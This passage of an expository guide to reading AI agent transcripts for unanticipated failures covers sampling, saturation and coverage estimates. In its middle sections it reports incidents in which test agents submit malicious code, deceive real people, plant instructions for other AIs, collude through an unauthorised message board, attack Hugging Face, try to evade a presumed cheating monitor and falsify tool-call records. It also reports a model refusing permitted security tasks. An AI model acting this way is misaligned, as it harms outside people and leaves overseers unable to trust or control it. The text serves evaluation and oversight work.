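A transcript shows what an agent did, but seldom which line of software caused it. Developers' bug reports often identify that line, because somebody has found the fault and fixed it. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected 13,602 closed bug reports and accepted code changes from 40 open-source projects for building agents. Two of the researchers coded a random sample of 385, in batches of 25, and met after each batch to settle difficult cases. They used open, axial and selective coding and identified 34 types of fault, 12 kinds of symptom and 12 kinds of root cause.

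Most of these faults are ordinary software problems. The largest category, with 72 faults, covers packages that wouldn't install or had changed in a way that broke something else. Only 24 faults showed up as odd behaviour by an agent, such as repeated steps, forgotten context or departures from its role.

The repairs in those 24 cases help show what caused the behaviour. In half of them, Shah and colleagues traced it to how the surrounding software tracked the agent's state. In another case, a wrong setting caused a project called Langflow to run the same sequence of steps several times, which produced duplicate tool calls. Someone coding the transcript would have written "repeats steps" and might well have blamed the model. Because the study links faults to their symptoms and causes, it is closer to axial coding as Corbin and Strauss meant it than a list of failures is.

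Bug reports are a poor place to look for unanticipated failures, however. Someone had already noticed and reported every fault in the sample, and usually fixed it, so only the pattern across faults could be new. The researchers also removed reports that developers couldn't reproduce, which is normal practice for software but could easily exclude a failure that an agent shows in one run out of fifty. The Lyon run would never have led to a report, because the user had no complaint.

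Shah and colleagues then asked 145 practitioners to rate how relevant each fault type was to their work. The average was 3.97 out of 5, and 83.8% said the list broadly matched their experience. This is good evidence that the categories matter in practice, but failures that most developers recognise are hardly unanticipated. The gaps the practitioners pointed out are more interesting. One said that many failures were cases where the output "looks correct but is logically wrong". Others mentioned agents misreading each other's messages, agents that kept working after they had solved the task, and work that stalled while waiting for human approval. MAST already had categories close to several of these. Such failures leave traces in transcripts, but often can't be fixed by repairing a single line of code.

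### Reading behind a pass rate

In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined 6,390 transcripts to find out whether their test scores could be trusted. Nine models had each made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The pass rate counts all failures alike, but as AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out, an agent that fails because it refuses the task or struggles with its tools may still have the ability being tested.

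The researchers first read failed transcripts from ten of the tasks and noted anything that suggested a bug or a model performing below its ability. They then measured how common these features were, using message counts, keyword searches, and an LLM judge that checked single messages for particular statements. As in grounded theory, they read first and decided what to count afterwards, though they didn't describe their method that way.

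AISI found that one model, which it calls B4, refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In these transcripts, about 95% of B4's messages were variants of an apology that it couldn't comply, and it usually entered them in the tool meant for submitting flags. B4 called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Judging by the pass rate alone, AISI would have underestimated what B4 might be able to do, because B4 hadn't tried the task in the attempts where it refused.

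Other models started working and then gave up. One ended with "Thank you for your participation, and goodbye!" In 20% to 60% of their messages on a set of unsolved tasks, three models declared the task unsolvable, asked for more information, or told the user what to do. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to "high".

Refusal was a familiar behaviour in 2025, but AISI hadn't expected one model to refuse as much as it did, or to do so through the submission tool. By the definition used here, a known behaviour in an unexpected place isn't a new failure category. It was still the study's most consequential finding, because it affected what AISI could claim about B4's abilities.

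The study also shows that such findings go out of date quickly. The newest model from each of the two developers almost never triggered the judge's checks. Parts of MAST may also be out of date, since it is based mainly on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A team that searches today's transcripts only for failures seen in 2025 could easily miss newer ones and conclude that the models have few problems.

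AISI lists several weaknesses in its method. The manual reading had no fixed protocol, so the notes didn't consistently record how often each feature occurred. The judge received one message at a time, without the model's reasoning or the output of its tools, so it couldn't have caught a failure that spans several steps. The transcripts read by hand all came from failed attempts, so the first reading would also have missed any run in which the model found the flag by cheating.

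### Two incidents, read afterwards

In the summer of 2026, two much more serious failures came to light during cybersecurity tests. In both cases, people read the transcripts closely only after they knew something had gone wrong.

The first happened at AISI, where security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. The team running the test began looking at the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Over the following hours and days, staff went through all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert reading. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

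AISI recorded each distinct action, assessed how much harm it could have done, and then grouped the actions. The 19 reduced to a few connected behaviours, of which the report describes four:

- trying to get malicious code accepted into a public software project
- deceiving and targeting real people
- planting instructions for other AI systems to follow
- cooperating with agents in other runs.

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so counting them separately overstates the independent evidence. Even the 10 runs weren't fully independent, since some agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind. A coder who reads each transcript separately would probably miss that connection, because each transcript shows only part of it.

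The group about deceiving people describes the agent's actions without settling what it believed. AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, or to what extent they thought the situation was a fictional test.

This is the clearest case so far of a failure that a team had not anticipated, because the test's design shows what the team expected. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It did not foresee that they would use that access against real people, and it had neither told them not to nor set up monitoring that would detect it. AI researchers in general had thought of the possibility much earlier, and the report describes this kind of deception as largely theoretical until recently.

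The second incident happened at OpenAI earlier in July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine how the agents had behaved and reasoned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its method in unusual detail.

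Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files from the board. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes). The investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which looked for patterns and picked out passages for a person to inspect. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided.

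The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and some of it was wrong. One left a large amount of data out of an early graph. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, when one agent submitted malicious code under a harmless description, the AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but METR says they had to defer substantially to the AI readers. METR also couldn't rule out deliberate misreporting, because the AI readers were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident.

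The investigators' understanding changed as they received more transcripts. OpenAI had assembled the first set, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR tested how complete the set was by drawing messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It found the transcripts for only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied every transcript it could find in which an agent had used the board. From this larger set, the investigators learned that a word they had taken for a phase of one of the agents' projects was the name of an agent.

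METR sorted the messages by purpose and tried to separate attempts to trick the scoring system from attempts to tamper with records. It merged these two categories because the automatic classifier was so poor at telling them apart.

The agents' reasoning explained things that their actions alone could not. Many agents had tasks they could not complete in the intended way, and they believed that the scoring system would check their transcripts for signs of cheating. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, but the agents put great effort into getting around it. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk, to gain information for the others. Cheating on impossible tasks was a known problem, but few test plans would have included agents that sacrifice their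 own score to help a group cheat.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own tool calls. Coders normally assume that a tool call in a transcript shows what the agent ran, so falsified records could mislead them. The cases METR found were small trials and easy to spot.

Both incidents may have involved tasks that were or seemed impossible. OpenAI was using a benchmark in which, by its authors' estimate, 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. At AISI, mistakes in the instructions led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but other agents overstepped the limits even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. A seemingly impossible task may make this behaviour more likely, but the behaviour can also occur without one.

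### Would routine coding have found them sooner?

Coding every transcript by hand would have been impractical. At the pace of Barke and colleagues' annotators, about 22 minutes per transcript, the 6,390 transcripts in AISI's earlier study would take one person about 2,300 hours, more than a working year. At 48 minutes each, the higher estimate for MAST, they would take over 5,000 hours. Many of OpenAI's transcripts were several million tokens long, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of steady reading. Machine reading can also be expensive. METR's investigation used about $300 of credits per transcript, compared with $1.80 for the MAST judge, although METR's figure also covered the analysis of the message board and the judge only had to apply a finished list of failure types.

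Reading a sample of the runs would have been practical at AISI. At Barke and colleagues' pace, 20 runs would take about seven hours, though these tasks would probably take longer. Ten of the 122 runs contained out-of-scope actions, so a random sample of 20 would have had about an 85% chance of including at least one of them, but only a 16% chance of including the run that produced the most serious sequence.

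Timing matters as much as sample size. The behaviour began on 25 July and the network alert came on 28 July, so someone who read the transcripts only after the test ended would have found it later than the alert. Reading them daily might have revealed it up to three days before the alert. Transcripts from earlier tests could have given more warning if they contained milder cases of the same behaviour. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for such cases, and the results will be better evidence on this question than any calculation.

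There is some evidence of earlier signs at OpenAI. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised, unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, about two months before the attack. The researchers may have recognised this pattern only in hindsight, but it could have been found at the time. An open coder who came across one of these boards would have had good reason to write a memo and look for others, even if no rule yet prohibited them.

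A reader also has to recognise that an odd passage matters, and somebody has to act on it. Cheating was already known by 2026. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had detected many cases of it. AISI had urged other evaluators in 2025 to read their transcripts, but its own first warning came from network traffic. It had considered the risk of open internet access with earlier models and judged it acceptable. By its own account, it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable.

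## Which transcripts should be read next?

The reader at the travel company now has four cases in the category "mistakes own effects for outside facts". Suppose the company stores 4,000 transcripts a month and she has time to read 100 more. She could pick them at random, start with those from customers who complained, or look for runs in which the agent placed a hold. Her choice affects which failures she finds and whether she can say how common they are.

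### Sampling to answer a question

In 1967, Glaser and Strauss told researchers to collect and code data at the same time and to use the emerging theory to choose what to collect next, which they called theoretical sampling. Charmaz (2012), in *The Power and Potential of Grounded Theory*, calls it the method's most misunderstood strategy, partly because people take "sampling" to mean choosing a group that represents a population. Theoretical sampling is meant to develop a category, so it can't start until the researcher has at least one, and it doesn't include choosing the first people, documents or sites to study.

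Cemri and colleagues chose their multi-agent systems before they had coded anything, so by this standard they didn't use theoretical sampling, although they use the term. Qualitative researchers call such a choice purposive sampling, and it is a sensible way to begin.

*Confused About Theoretical Sampling?* (Conlon, Timonen and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of people with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, in which early interviews guided the choice of later ones. The researchers first interviewed Irish patients who varied in type of disease, disability and stage. Feeling reassured by health professionals seemed to matter to these patients, but most of their accounts concerned one specialist national clinic. The researchers therefore went back to the patient register, found people who had never used the clinic, and asked what reassured them. Most participants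 were reassured by having control over their own care, whoever provided it. Since most patients on the register attended the clinic, choosing at random would mainly have produced more accounts of the clinic.

Theoretical sampling can also help separate two explanations that coincide in the data. In *Getting Used to It, but Still Unwelcome*, a study of physical identity in later life, participants in their eighties differed from younger ones, but they also all had health conditions, so either age or health could explain the difference. The researchers therefore looked for people in their eighties without health conditions.

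Someone reading transcripts usually searches an existing collection, and Conlon and colleagues show that this can work too. After finishing a study of care services with 104 participants, two researchers noticed that professionals sympathized with home care workers but also described some as incompetent or neglectful. They went back to the accounts of 31 professionals to look for such contradictions. How well this works depends on how detailed the stored data are. If the travel company didn't record what its tools returned, nobody could trace the last seat in run 2 to the agent's holds.

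### Following up the travel category

The reader wants to know why the agent allowed for its own hold in run 8 but not in run 2. It had placed one hold in run 8, to keep seats for the customer, and two in run 2, to compare fares. Either the number of holds or their purpose could explain the difference, so she looks for runs where the agent placed one hold to compare fares or several to keep seats.

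She searches for the tool calls that place holds and reads the agent's reasoning to see what each hold was for. Searching for "nearly sold out" would be quicker, but it would return only failures with that wording and miss the runs in which the agent understood the effect of its hold. Suppose she reads 12 runs with a single comparison hold and 12 with several holds for keeping seats. The agent misreads the effect of its hold in seven runs of the first type but only one of the second. The purpose of a hold now looks more important than the number of holds, and the team might try having the agent release comparison holds before its next search.

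She should also look for negative cases, which contradict her tentative finding. She suspects that the failure requires a tool that leaves something behind and a later step that looks in the same place. Runs that meet this condition without a failure show that it isn't sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, she has to read runs in which the agent left nothing behind. Suppose that in one, a hotel cuts its price and the agent writes, "I've got the price down for you." The agent has taken credit for a change it didn't cause, which is the reverse of the original failure. She could start a separate category, or widen the first to "loses track of who caused a change".

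Researchers who interview people sometimes recruit more participants to look for accounts that differ from their emerging findings. *I am a Black man in Canada!*, a study of young people's encounters with the police and the welfare system, did this by recruiting more people with direct experience of criminal justice or child welfare.

How much a negative case matters depends on the claim. In *Competition pressure and psychological resilience among university teachers*, one teacher completely rejected companion counselling, and the researchers treated this as overturning their inference that such support generally benefits teachers in competitions. But one exception doesn't refute a claim about what generally happens. The case was more useful for suggesting when the support might not help, such as when a teacher values personal space or has little time to prepare. Similarly, a model can fail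 on one attempt and succeed on the next with identical instructions, so one good run doesn't refute a failure category. But several good runs with something in common may reveal a condition that the category's definition should include.

### Making transcripts to order

Unlike an interviewer studying a patient's past illness, the travel team can repeat a case and change one detail. They can run the agent again on the same request, with the same five seats, but change the search result to read "one left, plus four held by you". If the agent stops warning of scarcity, the missing label was part of the cause. Stored transcripts rarely allow such a clear comparison, because real runs differ in many ways at once. Repeating a run also reveals occasional failures. A failure that occurs in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 attempts, and a 92% chance in 50.

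A researcher who creates transcripts to order can only include situations she has thought of, so these transcripts are better for understanding a known category of failure than for finding an unknown one. She can also keep adjusting a scenario until the model fails, which shows that the failure is possible but not that any customer is likely to encounter it.

Artificial settings can also contain clues that they are tests. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, METR and other organisations, mentions a case from AgentHarm, a test of agents' harmful behaviour. Error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in a test. Researchers discovered this only later.

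### Random, stratified, extreme and signal-led reading

When there is no category to develop yet, the reader needs some other way to choose.

| Selection | In the travel company's pool | Main strength | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any 100 of the 4,000 transcripts | needs no idea of what a failure looks like | rare failures |
| Stratified | a set number from each group, such as flights, trains and hotels | covers small groups | failures unrelated to the chosen groups |
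| Extreme cases | the longest and shortest runs | shows loops, shortcuts and early surrender | failures in runs of ordinary length |
| Signal-led | complaints, tool errors, surprising results | yields many failures per hour | failures that leave no signal |

Dubois and colleagues recommend reading transcripts of different lengths, both passes and failures, and tasks on which repeated attempts get very different scores. They would over-represent small groups that matter, such as conversations about mental health crises, even if these make up only 5% of transcripts. For agents, they suggest reading runs that hit an error or nearly reached the message limit, which may indicate faulty tools or a badly designed task. A success in suspiciously few steps may mean the agent found an unintended shortcut. They also recommend looking at models that solve hard tasks but fail easier ones.

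Each of these signals reflects an expectation about how failures look from outside. The user in the Lyon run had no reason to complain, and the travel customer in run 2 might have paid and been grateful for the warning. A reader who follows only signals would probably never open either transcript, so anyone looking for unanticipated failures should reserve some time for reading transcripts chosen at random.

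Dubois and colleagues also suggest covering more transcripts by reading only the start and end of some, or about five turns on either side of an interesting moment. They still want some transcripts read in full, because that is the only reliable way to catch failures that span many steps, like the one in the Lyon run.

Choosing groups also involves assumptions. Breckenridge and Jones, in a newcomers' guide to theoretical sampling, warn that researchers who sample only by demographic characteristics assume that those characteristics matter to the theory. Someone who sorts the travel runs into flights, trains and hotels likewise assumes that the type of booking matters, but the new category appeared in more than one type.

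### Why a chosen sample can't give a rate

Suppose customers complained in 200 of the 4,000 runs. The reader picks 50 of these at random and another 50 from the runs without a complaint. The table shows what she would find if both samples matched their groups exactly.

| | Complaint | No complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in the pool | 200 | 3,800 | 4,000 |
| Transcripts with a failure | 120 (60%) | 228 (6%) | 348 (8.7%) |
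| Transcripts she reads | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Failures she finds | 30 | 3 | 33 |

A third of the transcripts she reads contain a failure, nearly four times the 8.7% share in the whole pool. Reading more transcripts in the same proportions wouldn't correct this difference, because half of her sample would still come from a group that makes up 5% of the pool.

She can correct the figure because she knows each transcript's chance of selection. A complaint had a 50 in 200 chance, so each one she reads stands for four. Any other transcript had a 50 in 3,800 chance and stands for 76. In general, the estimated share is

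(1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)

where N is the number of transcripts in the pool, yᵢ is 1 if transcript i contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't, πᵢ is its chance of selection, and the sum runs over the transcripts read. Here that gives (30 × 4 + 3 × 76) / 4,000, or 8.7%.

The corrected estimate is still imprecise, because most of it depends on three transcripts that each count 76 times. Even if the 60% for complaints were exactly right, a 95% confidence interval for the overall share would run from about 4% to 19%. A simple random sample of 100 would narrow that slightly, to about 4% to 16%. It would contain only about nine failures, compared with 33 in her sample, but about six of the nine would come from customers who hadn't complained, compared with three of the 33. So following complaints is a poor way even to discover failures that customers don't notice.

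Weighting fails if some transcripts had no chance of selection, or if their chance of selection is unknown. Theoretical sampling usually creates both problems, because the reader picks each batch to follow up an idea from the last. The remedy is to discover categories in a sample chosen this way, settle their definitions, and then count them in a new random sample.

The percentages for Cemri and colleagues' 14 failure categories have a similar limitation. Of their 1,642 transcripts, 46% came from the two simulated software companies, ChatDev and MetaGPT, and 36% came from AG2. HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus supplied under 2% each. The researchers chose this mix, which doesn't represent any known population of users. The ranking of failures could be quite different with more of AppWorld's email and music tasks.

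Readers can judge such figures only if they know how the researchers chose the data. Breckenridge and Jones object to grounded theory papers that describe the sample once, as if it had been fixed from the start. They want each sampling decision reported and justified where it affected the theory. For transcripts, a short log would be enough if it recorded the question behind each batch, the search used, how many transcripts matched, how many the researchers opened, and what changed in the codebook.

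### Evidence that choosing cleverly helps

Surprisingly little evidence supports theoretical sampling. Charmaz calls it one of grounded theory's most advantageous strategies but also one of its least used. *Applications of Grounded Theory Methodology to Investigate Hearing Loss* reviewed studies in that field and found that they applied and reported theoretical sampling poorly. It also cites a review of nursing research in which half of the grounded theory studies used only purposive sampling. The case for theoretical sampling therefore rests largely on worked examples like the ALS study, which don't show what the same number of randomly chosen interviews would have revealed.

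Lu and colleagues did run a comparison, with their automated coding system and transcripts from a software-repair agent. They tried four ways of choosing each batch, three times each:

- drawing at random
- drawing from each of several automatically formed groups of similar transcripts
- favouring the most representative transcripts within those groups
- taking the current codebook into account.

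No sampling method was consistently best. Random sampling met the system's stopping rule after the fewest batches, and the codebooks were of similar size. Sampling guided by the codebook took longer but left fewer categories with only a handful of cases. It also scored about 0.99 on Chao1 coverage, an estimate of the share of all categories that a codebook contains, based on how many have appeared only once or twice. On other datasets, some alternatives were faster than random sampling, but not reliably. Lu and colleagues used random sampling for their main results, although their published algorithm labels this step "theoretical sampling".

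This is a reason to doubt that elaborate selection will produce a longer list of failures, but it is weaker evidence against theoretical sampling. All the transcripts in the four-way test came from one agent doing one kind of work, so a random batch probably contained most of the common failures. Stopping sooner isn't clearly an advantage, since a method for finding what the codebook lacks should take longer to run out of new material. Theoretical sampling is also meant to explain the categories better, which the comparison didn't measure.

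The advantage is easier to see when the relevant runs are rare. If 40 of the travel company's 4,000 runs contain a single comparison hold, a random sample of 100 would include one of them on average, while a search of the tool calls would find all 40.

### What the pool leaves out

No selection method can pick a transcript that was left out of the pool. In a worked example, Dubois and colleagues remove empty and incomplete runs and check that each combination of model and test has the same number of attempts. This makes models easier to compare, but a run may be incomplete because the agent stalled or broke something. Someone looking for unknown failures should therefore read a few of the empty and incomplete runs before removing them.

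A pool of test transcripts has other gaps. Test tasks usually have a clear goal and a definite end, while a real customer may change their mind halfway through or leave without explanation. Recent models also often write that they may be in a test. That suspicion may make a model more careful than it would be with customers, or less careful if it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

Dubois and colleagues suggest searching for words such as "test", "scenario" and "roleplay" to find cases where a model suspects it is being tested. This search misses any suspicion the model doesn't express, and it returns many irrelevant passages from programming agents, which often write about software tests. Comparing runs where the model voices suspicion with the rest is also unreliable, because a strange task can cause both the suspicion and the bad behaviour. Removing the clue, such as the file path in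 AgentHarm, and rerunning the task would be more informative.

Transcripts of real use avoid some of these problems, but they are harder to obtain. Lu and colleagues used only public benchmark transcripts, and they note that applying their method to users' content would require separate consent and a privacy review. If some customers refuse consent, weighting can't make up for their absence. Dubois and colleagues advise checking whether users knew they were being recorded, since this may affect what they ask.

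Even a modest random sample of real use can help show how common a failure found in testing is. If the travel team finds a failure in its tests but sees no case of it in 300 randomly chosen customer transcripts, it can be about 95% confident that the failure occurs in fewer than 1% of the transcripts in the pool it sampled from, provided the reader would have recognised the failure.

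## When has enough been read?

Suppose the travel company's reader has finished her hundred extra transcripts and wants to stop because the last fifteen only repeated failures already in her codebook. A qualitative researcher might say that she has reached saturation, the point at which further data yield nothing new. Researchers often give saturation as their reason for ending a study, but they disagree about which kinds of new findings must stop appearing first.

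### Four meanings of saturation

Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, sorted the published definitions into four kinds.

| Term | The researcher stops when | In the travel example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical saturation | new data add no properties to the categories | more runs add nothing about when the agent mistakes its own effects for outside facts |
| Inductive thematic saturation | no new codes or themes appear | she writes no new codes |
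| A priori thematic saturation | the data contain enough examples of categories chosen beforehand | she has several cases of every failure on the team's old list |
| Data saturation | new data repeat earlier data | the runs start to look alike, even before she codes them |

By "saturation", Glaser and Strauss (1967) meant theoretical saturation, and they expected researchers to seek out varied groups before claiming it. A priori saturation doesn't help find unanticipated failures, because a reader could reach it without noticing any. Data saturation is risky because analysis can reveal differences in material that looks alike. For example, the model hurried the customer in both runs 2 and 4, and the reader saw that these were different failures only when she compared them.

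Most people who read transcripts for failures stop when no new categories appear, usually well before they understand the categories they have. In *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024) review the research on interview studies and suggest 9 interviews for saturation of themes but 24 for saturation of their meaning. The travel reader already had her main category when she learned that holds placed to compare fares cause more trouble than holds placed to keep seats. She might have missed this if she had been counting only new categories.

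Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) used the stricter meaning of saturation in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*. They interviewed 36 practitioners who build AI agents and claimed saturation because the last 11 interviews added no new properties or relationships. They deliberately varied the participants' countries, seniority and types of company, since a small, uniform sample can give a false impression of saturation. A hundred transcripts of flight bookings could give the same false impression about an agent that also books hotels.

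All four meanings share a logical problem. Saunders and colleagues point out that a claim of saturation is a prediction about data nobody has collected, and that the only way to test it is to collect more. Many researchers seem uneasy about this. One team found no new themes after its tenth interview, declared saturation, and then did two more interviews to make sure. Saunders and colleagues prefer to treat saturation as a matter of degree and ask how much is enough.

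### What studies of interviews found

Several researchers have measured how quickly new themes run out. The best-known study is by Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), who analysed 60 interviews with female sex workers in West Africa and identified 114 themes. The first six interviews contained 70% of the themes and the first twelve contained 92%. These are percentages of the themes found in the 60 interviews, so they had to reach 100% by the last one, even if further interviews might have added new themes.

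*A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) proposes a measure that researchers can use during a study. They count the themes in the first few interviews, then compare the number of new themes in each short run of later interviews with that count. In the paper's example, the first four interviews yield 37 themes. Interviews 5 and 6 add seven more, or 19% of 37. Interviews 6 and 7 add four (11%), and interviews 7 and 8 add one (3%). A researcher who accepts up to 5% new information would stop there, and a stricter one would wait for a run that adds nothing.

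They tried these rules on three finished studies of 40, 48 and 60 interviews, drawing 10,000 random resamples from each. Under the strictest rule they tested, which was to wait for three interviews in a row with no new codes, the median stopping point was 14 to 16 interviews, plus the three that confirmed it. By then they had typically found 89% or 90% of the codes in two of the studies, but only 76% in the third, which had the most varied participants. The resampling could draw the same interview twice, and a repeated interview never adds a code, so the stopping points may be a little earlier than they would be in practice.

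*Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (Hennink and Kaiser, 2022) found 23 articles that assessed saturation, 17 with real data and six with statistical models. The sample sizes in this literature, about a dozen or two interviews, are far too small for a study of AI transcripts, which differ from interviews in ways that require more reading.

An interviewer asks everyone much the same questions, so most themes have a chance to come up every time. A transcript records only one task, so it can show an agent misreading a calendar only if the task led the agent to open one. Interview themes are also common. Guest and colleagues cite a calculation that a theme shared by 55% of the population has a 99% chance of appearing in at least one of six interviews. For a failure that occurs in 2% of runs, it takes 228 transcripts to have the same chance of seeing it at least once. And nearly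 every interview contains something to code, while many transcripts contain no failure. At the 8.7% failure rate in the earlier example, a reader would have to open about 140 transcripts to find 12 with failures.

Probability calculations suit transcripts better than interviews. Guest and colleagues object to using them for interviews because researchers seldom choose participants at random, and because a theme may apply to a person who doesn't mention it. The reader of the travel transcripts can draw them at random from a complete pool, and if the agent didn't pay without approval in a given run, that failure is absent from the run.

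### Twenty transcripts without anything new

Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, advise developers to review at least 100 transcripts and continue until further transcripts stop revealing new failure categories or changing existing ones. They don't say how many transcripts in a row should add nothing new before developers stop.

According to Kortix's *error analysis*, an instruction file that a coding agent can use to guide a developer through the process, the developer can stop after roughly 100 transcripts if the last 20 contained no new type of failure. The file refers to several others in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, a collection that Husain and Shankar published in March 2026, so it probably began as part of that collection. However, their current advice doesn't include the figure of 20.

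To test the rule, suppose a failure category occurs in a share p of all transcripts, and the reader draws n of them at random. Each transcript lacks the failure with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n lack it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a category present in 2% of transcripts, this is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, with 20 transcripts and 13% with 100.

| Share of transcripts with the failure | Chance of missing it in 20 | Chance of missing it in 100 | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of at least one case |
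|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 2,995 |

Twenty transcripts without a new category are therefore weak evidence that enough has been read. Most of the evidence comes from the hundred that the reader has to open first. Those are enough to find failures that occur in at least 5% of transcripts, but they are much less reliable for rarer ones. If a product has ten failure categories that each occur in 1% of transcripts, a random hundred will miss between three and four of them on average.

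The last column is close to 3 divided by the share, because 0.05 is about e⁻³. The same approximation gives the "rule of three": if a failure is absent from n random transcripts, the reader can be about 95% confident that its true share is below 3/n. With 100 transcripts, the limit is 3%. Even if Cemri and colleagues' 150 transcripts had been a random sample, a failure missing from all of them could still have occurred in up to 2% of runs.

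The rule of three also gives an upper limit on how common all the unseen categories are together. After 20 random transcripts with nothing new, as many as one in seven of the remaining transcripts could still contain a new kind of failure (the exact limit is 14%). The true figure could be higher if the reader had kept reading until she reached a run with nothing new, because she would have stopped at the first such run even if it occurred by chance.

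These figures assume that she recognises every failure she reads. If she notices only half the cases of a category, it is effectively half as common. The chance that she will miss a failure present in 2% of transcripts after reading a hundred of them then rises from 13% to 37%.

In Husain and Shankar's newer workflow, an AI agent takes over the search after the first 30 transcripts. The agent looks for more cases of known failures, so finding no new categories in its results is weak evidence that none remain. Most of the open-ended discovery therefore has to happen in the first 30 transcripts, but 30 random transcripts have a 55% chance of missing a failure that occurs in 2% of runs. A developer who follows this workflow could read some randomly chosen transcripts separately from the agent's suggestions and judge saturation by those alone. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About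 AI Evals* (2025), Husain and Shankar describe their advice as opinions about what works in most cases.

### Estimating what remains unseen

Calculating the miss probability requires a value for p, which nobody knows for an unseen category. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a limited number of sightings. They look at the rarest species in the sample, because if many species were seen only once, the forest probably has others that were not seen at all.

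Suppose the travel team has now coded 120 failures, drawn at random, and sorted them into nine categories. Four of the categories contain a single failure and two contain exactly two. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next failure belongs to a new category:

f₁ / n = 4 / 120 ≈ 3.3%

Here f₁ is the number of categories seen once and n is the number of failures. If the 120 failures were shuffled and read again, the last one would add a new category only if it were the only case in that category, which is true of four of the 120. The estimate is rough with counts this small, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about zero to 8%.

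The estimate is per failure, so the number of transcripts left to read depends on how often failures occur. If one transcript in ten contains a failure, the reader should expect to open about 300 more before she finds a new category. That would take three hours at the pace in Husain and Shankar's course, but 110 hours at the pace of Barke and colleagues' annotators. She can then weigh that time against the value of one new category. Tran and colleagues, whose work Guest and colleagues review, define saturation in a similar way. They used models from ecology to predict how many themes new survey participants would add, and defined saturation as the point where the expected gain from another participant no longer justifies adding one.

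Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many categories exist in total. It adds the estimated number of unseen categories to the number observed, using f₂, the number of categories seen exactly twice:

9 + f₁² / (2f₂) = 9 + 16/4 = 13

This form tends to overshoot in small samples and breaks down when f₂ is zero. The bias-corrected form gives a lower figure:

9 + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)) = 9 + 12/6 = 11

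So between two and four categories probably remain unseen. The categories the team has found may cover about 97% of its agent's failures but make up only 69% to 82% of all the categories that exist. The team should report the share of failures to someone estimating next month's complaints, and the share of categories to someone looking for unanticipated dangers.

Even 13 is better understood as a minimum. Chao1 estimates the number of unseen categories from the number seen once (f₁) and the number seen twice (f₂). If all categories were equally common, the estimate would be about right on average. When they differ in frequency, as failures nearly always do, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number of unseen categories is at least as large as the formula implies. The estimate can be too low because it misses extremely rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million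 runs will almost certainly be absent from the sample, so fifty such failures could exist without changing f₁, f₂ or the estimate.

Both estimators also assume that failures are independent random draws from a pool that stays the same, and that the coder has put each one in the right category. Real coding can easily break these assumptions. An agent that repeats the same mistake thirty times in one run adds thirty failures but little new information, so it is safer to count each category once per transcript. Ecologists use a related estimator, Chao2, for counts of this kind. A single mislabelled case can also add a false category to the count.

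Theoretical sampling breaks the assumption of random draws. If the reader searches for holds and finds 80 more cases of her main category, the Good-Turing estimate falls from 3.3% (4/120) to 2% (4/200), although she has learned nothing about other kinds of failure. As with failure rates, she should calculate these estimates from a random sample.

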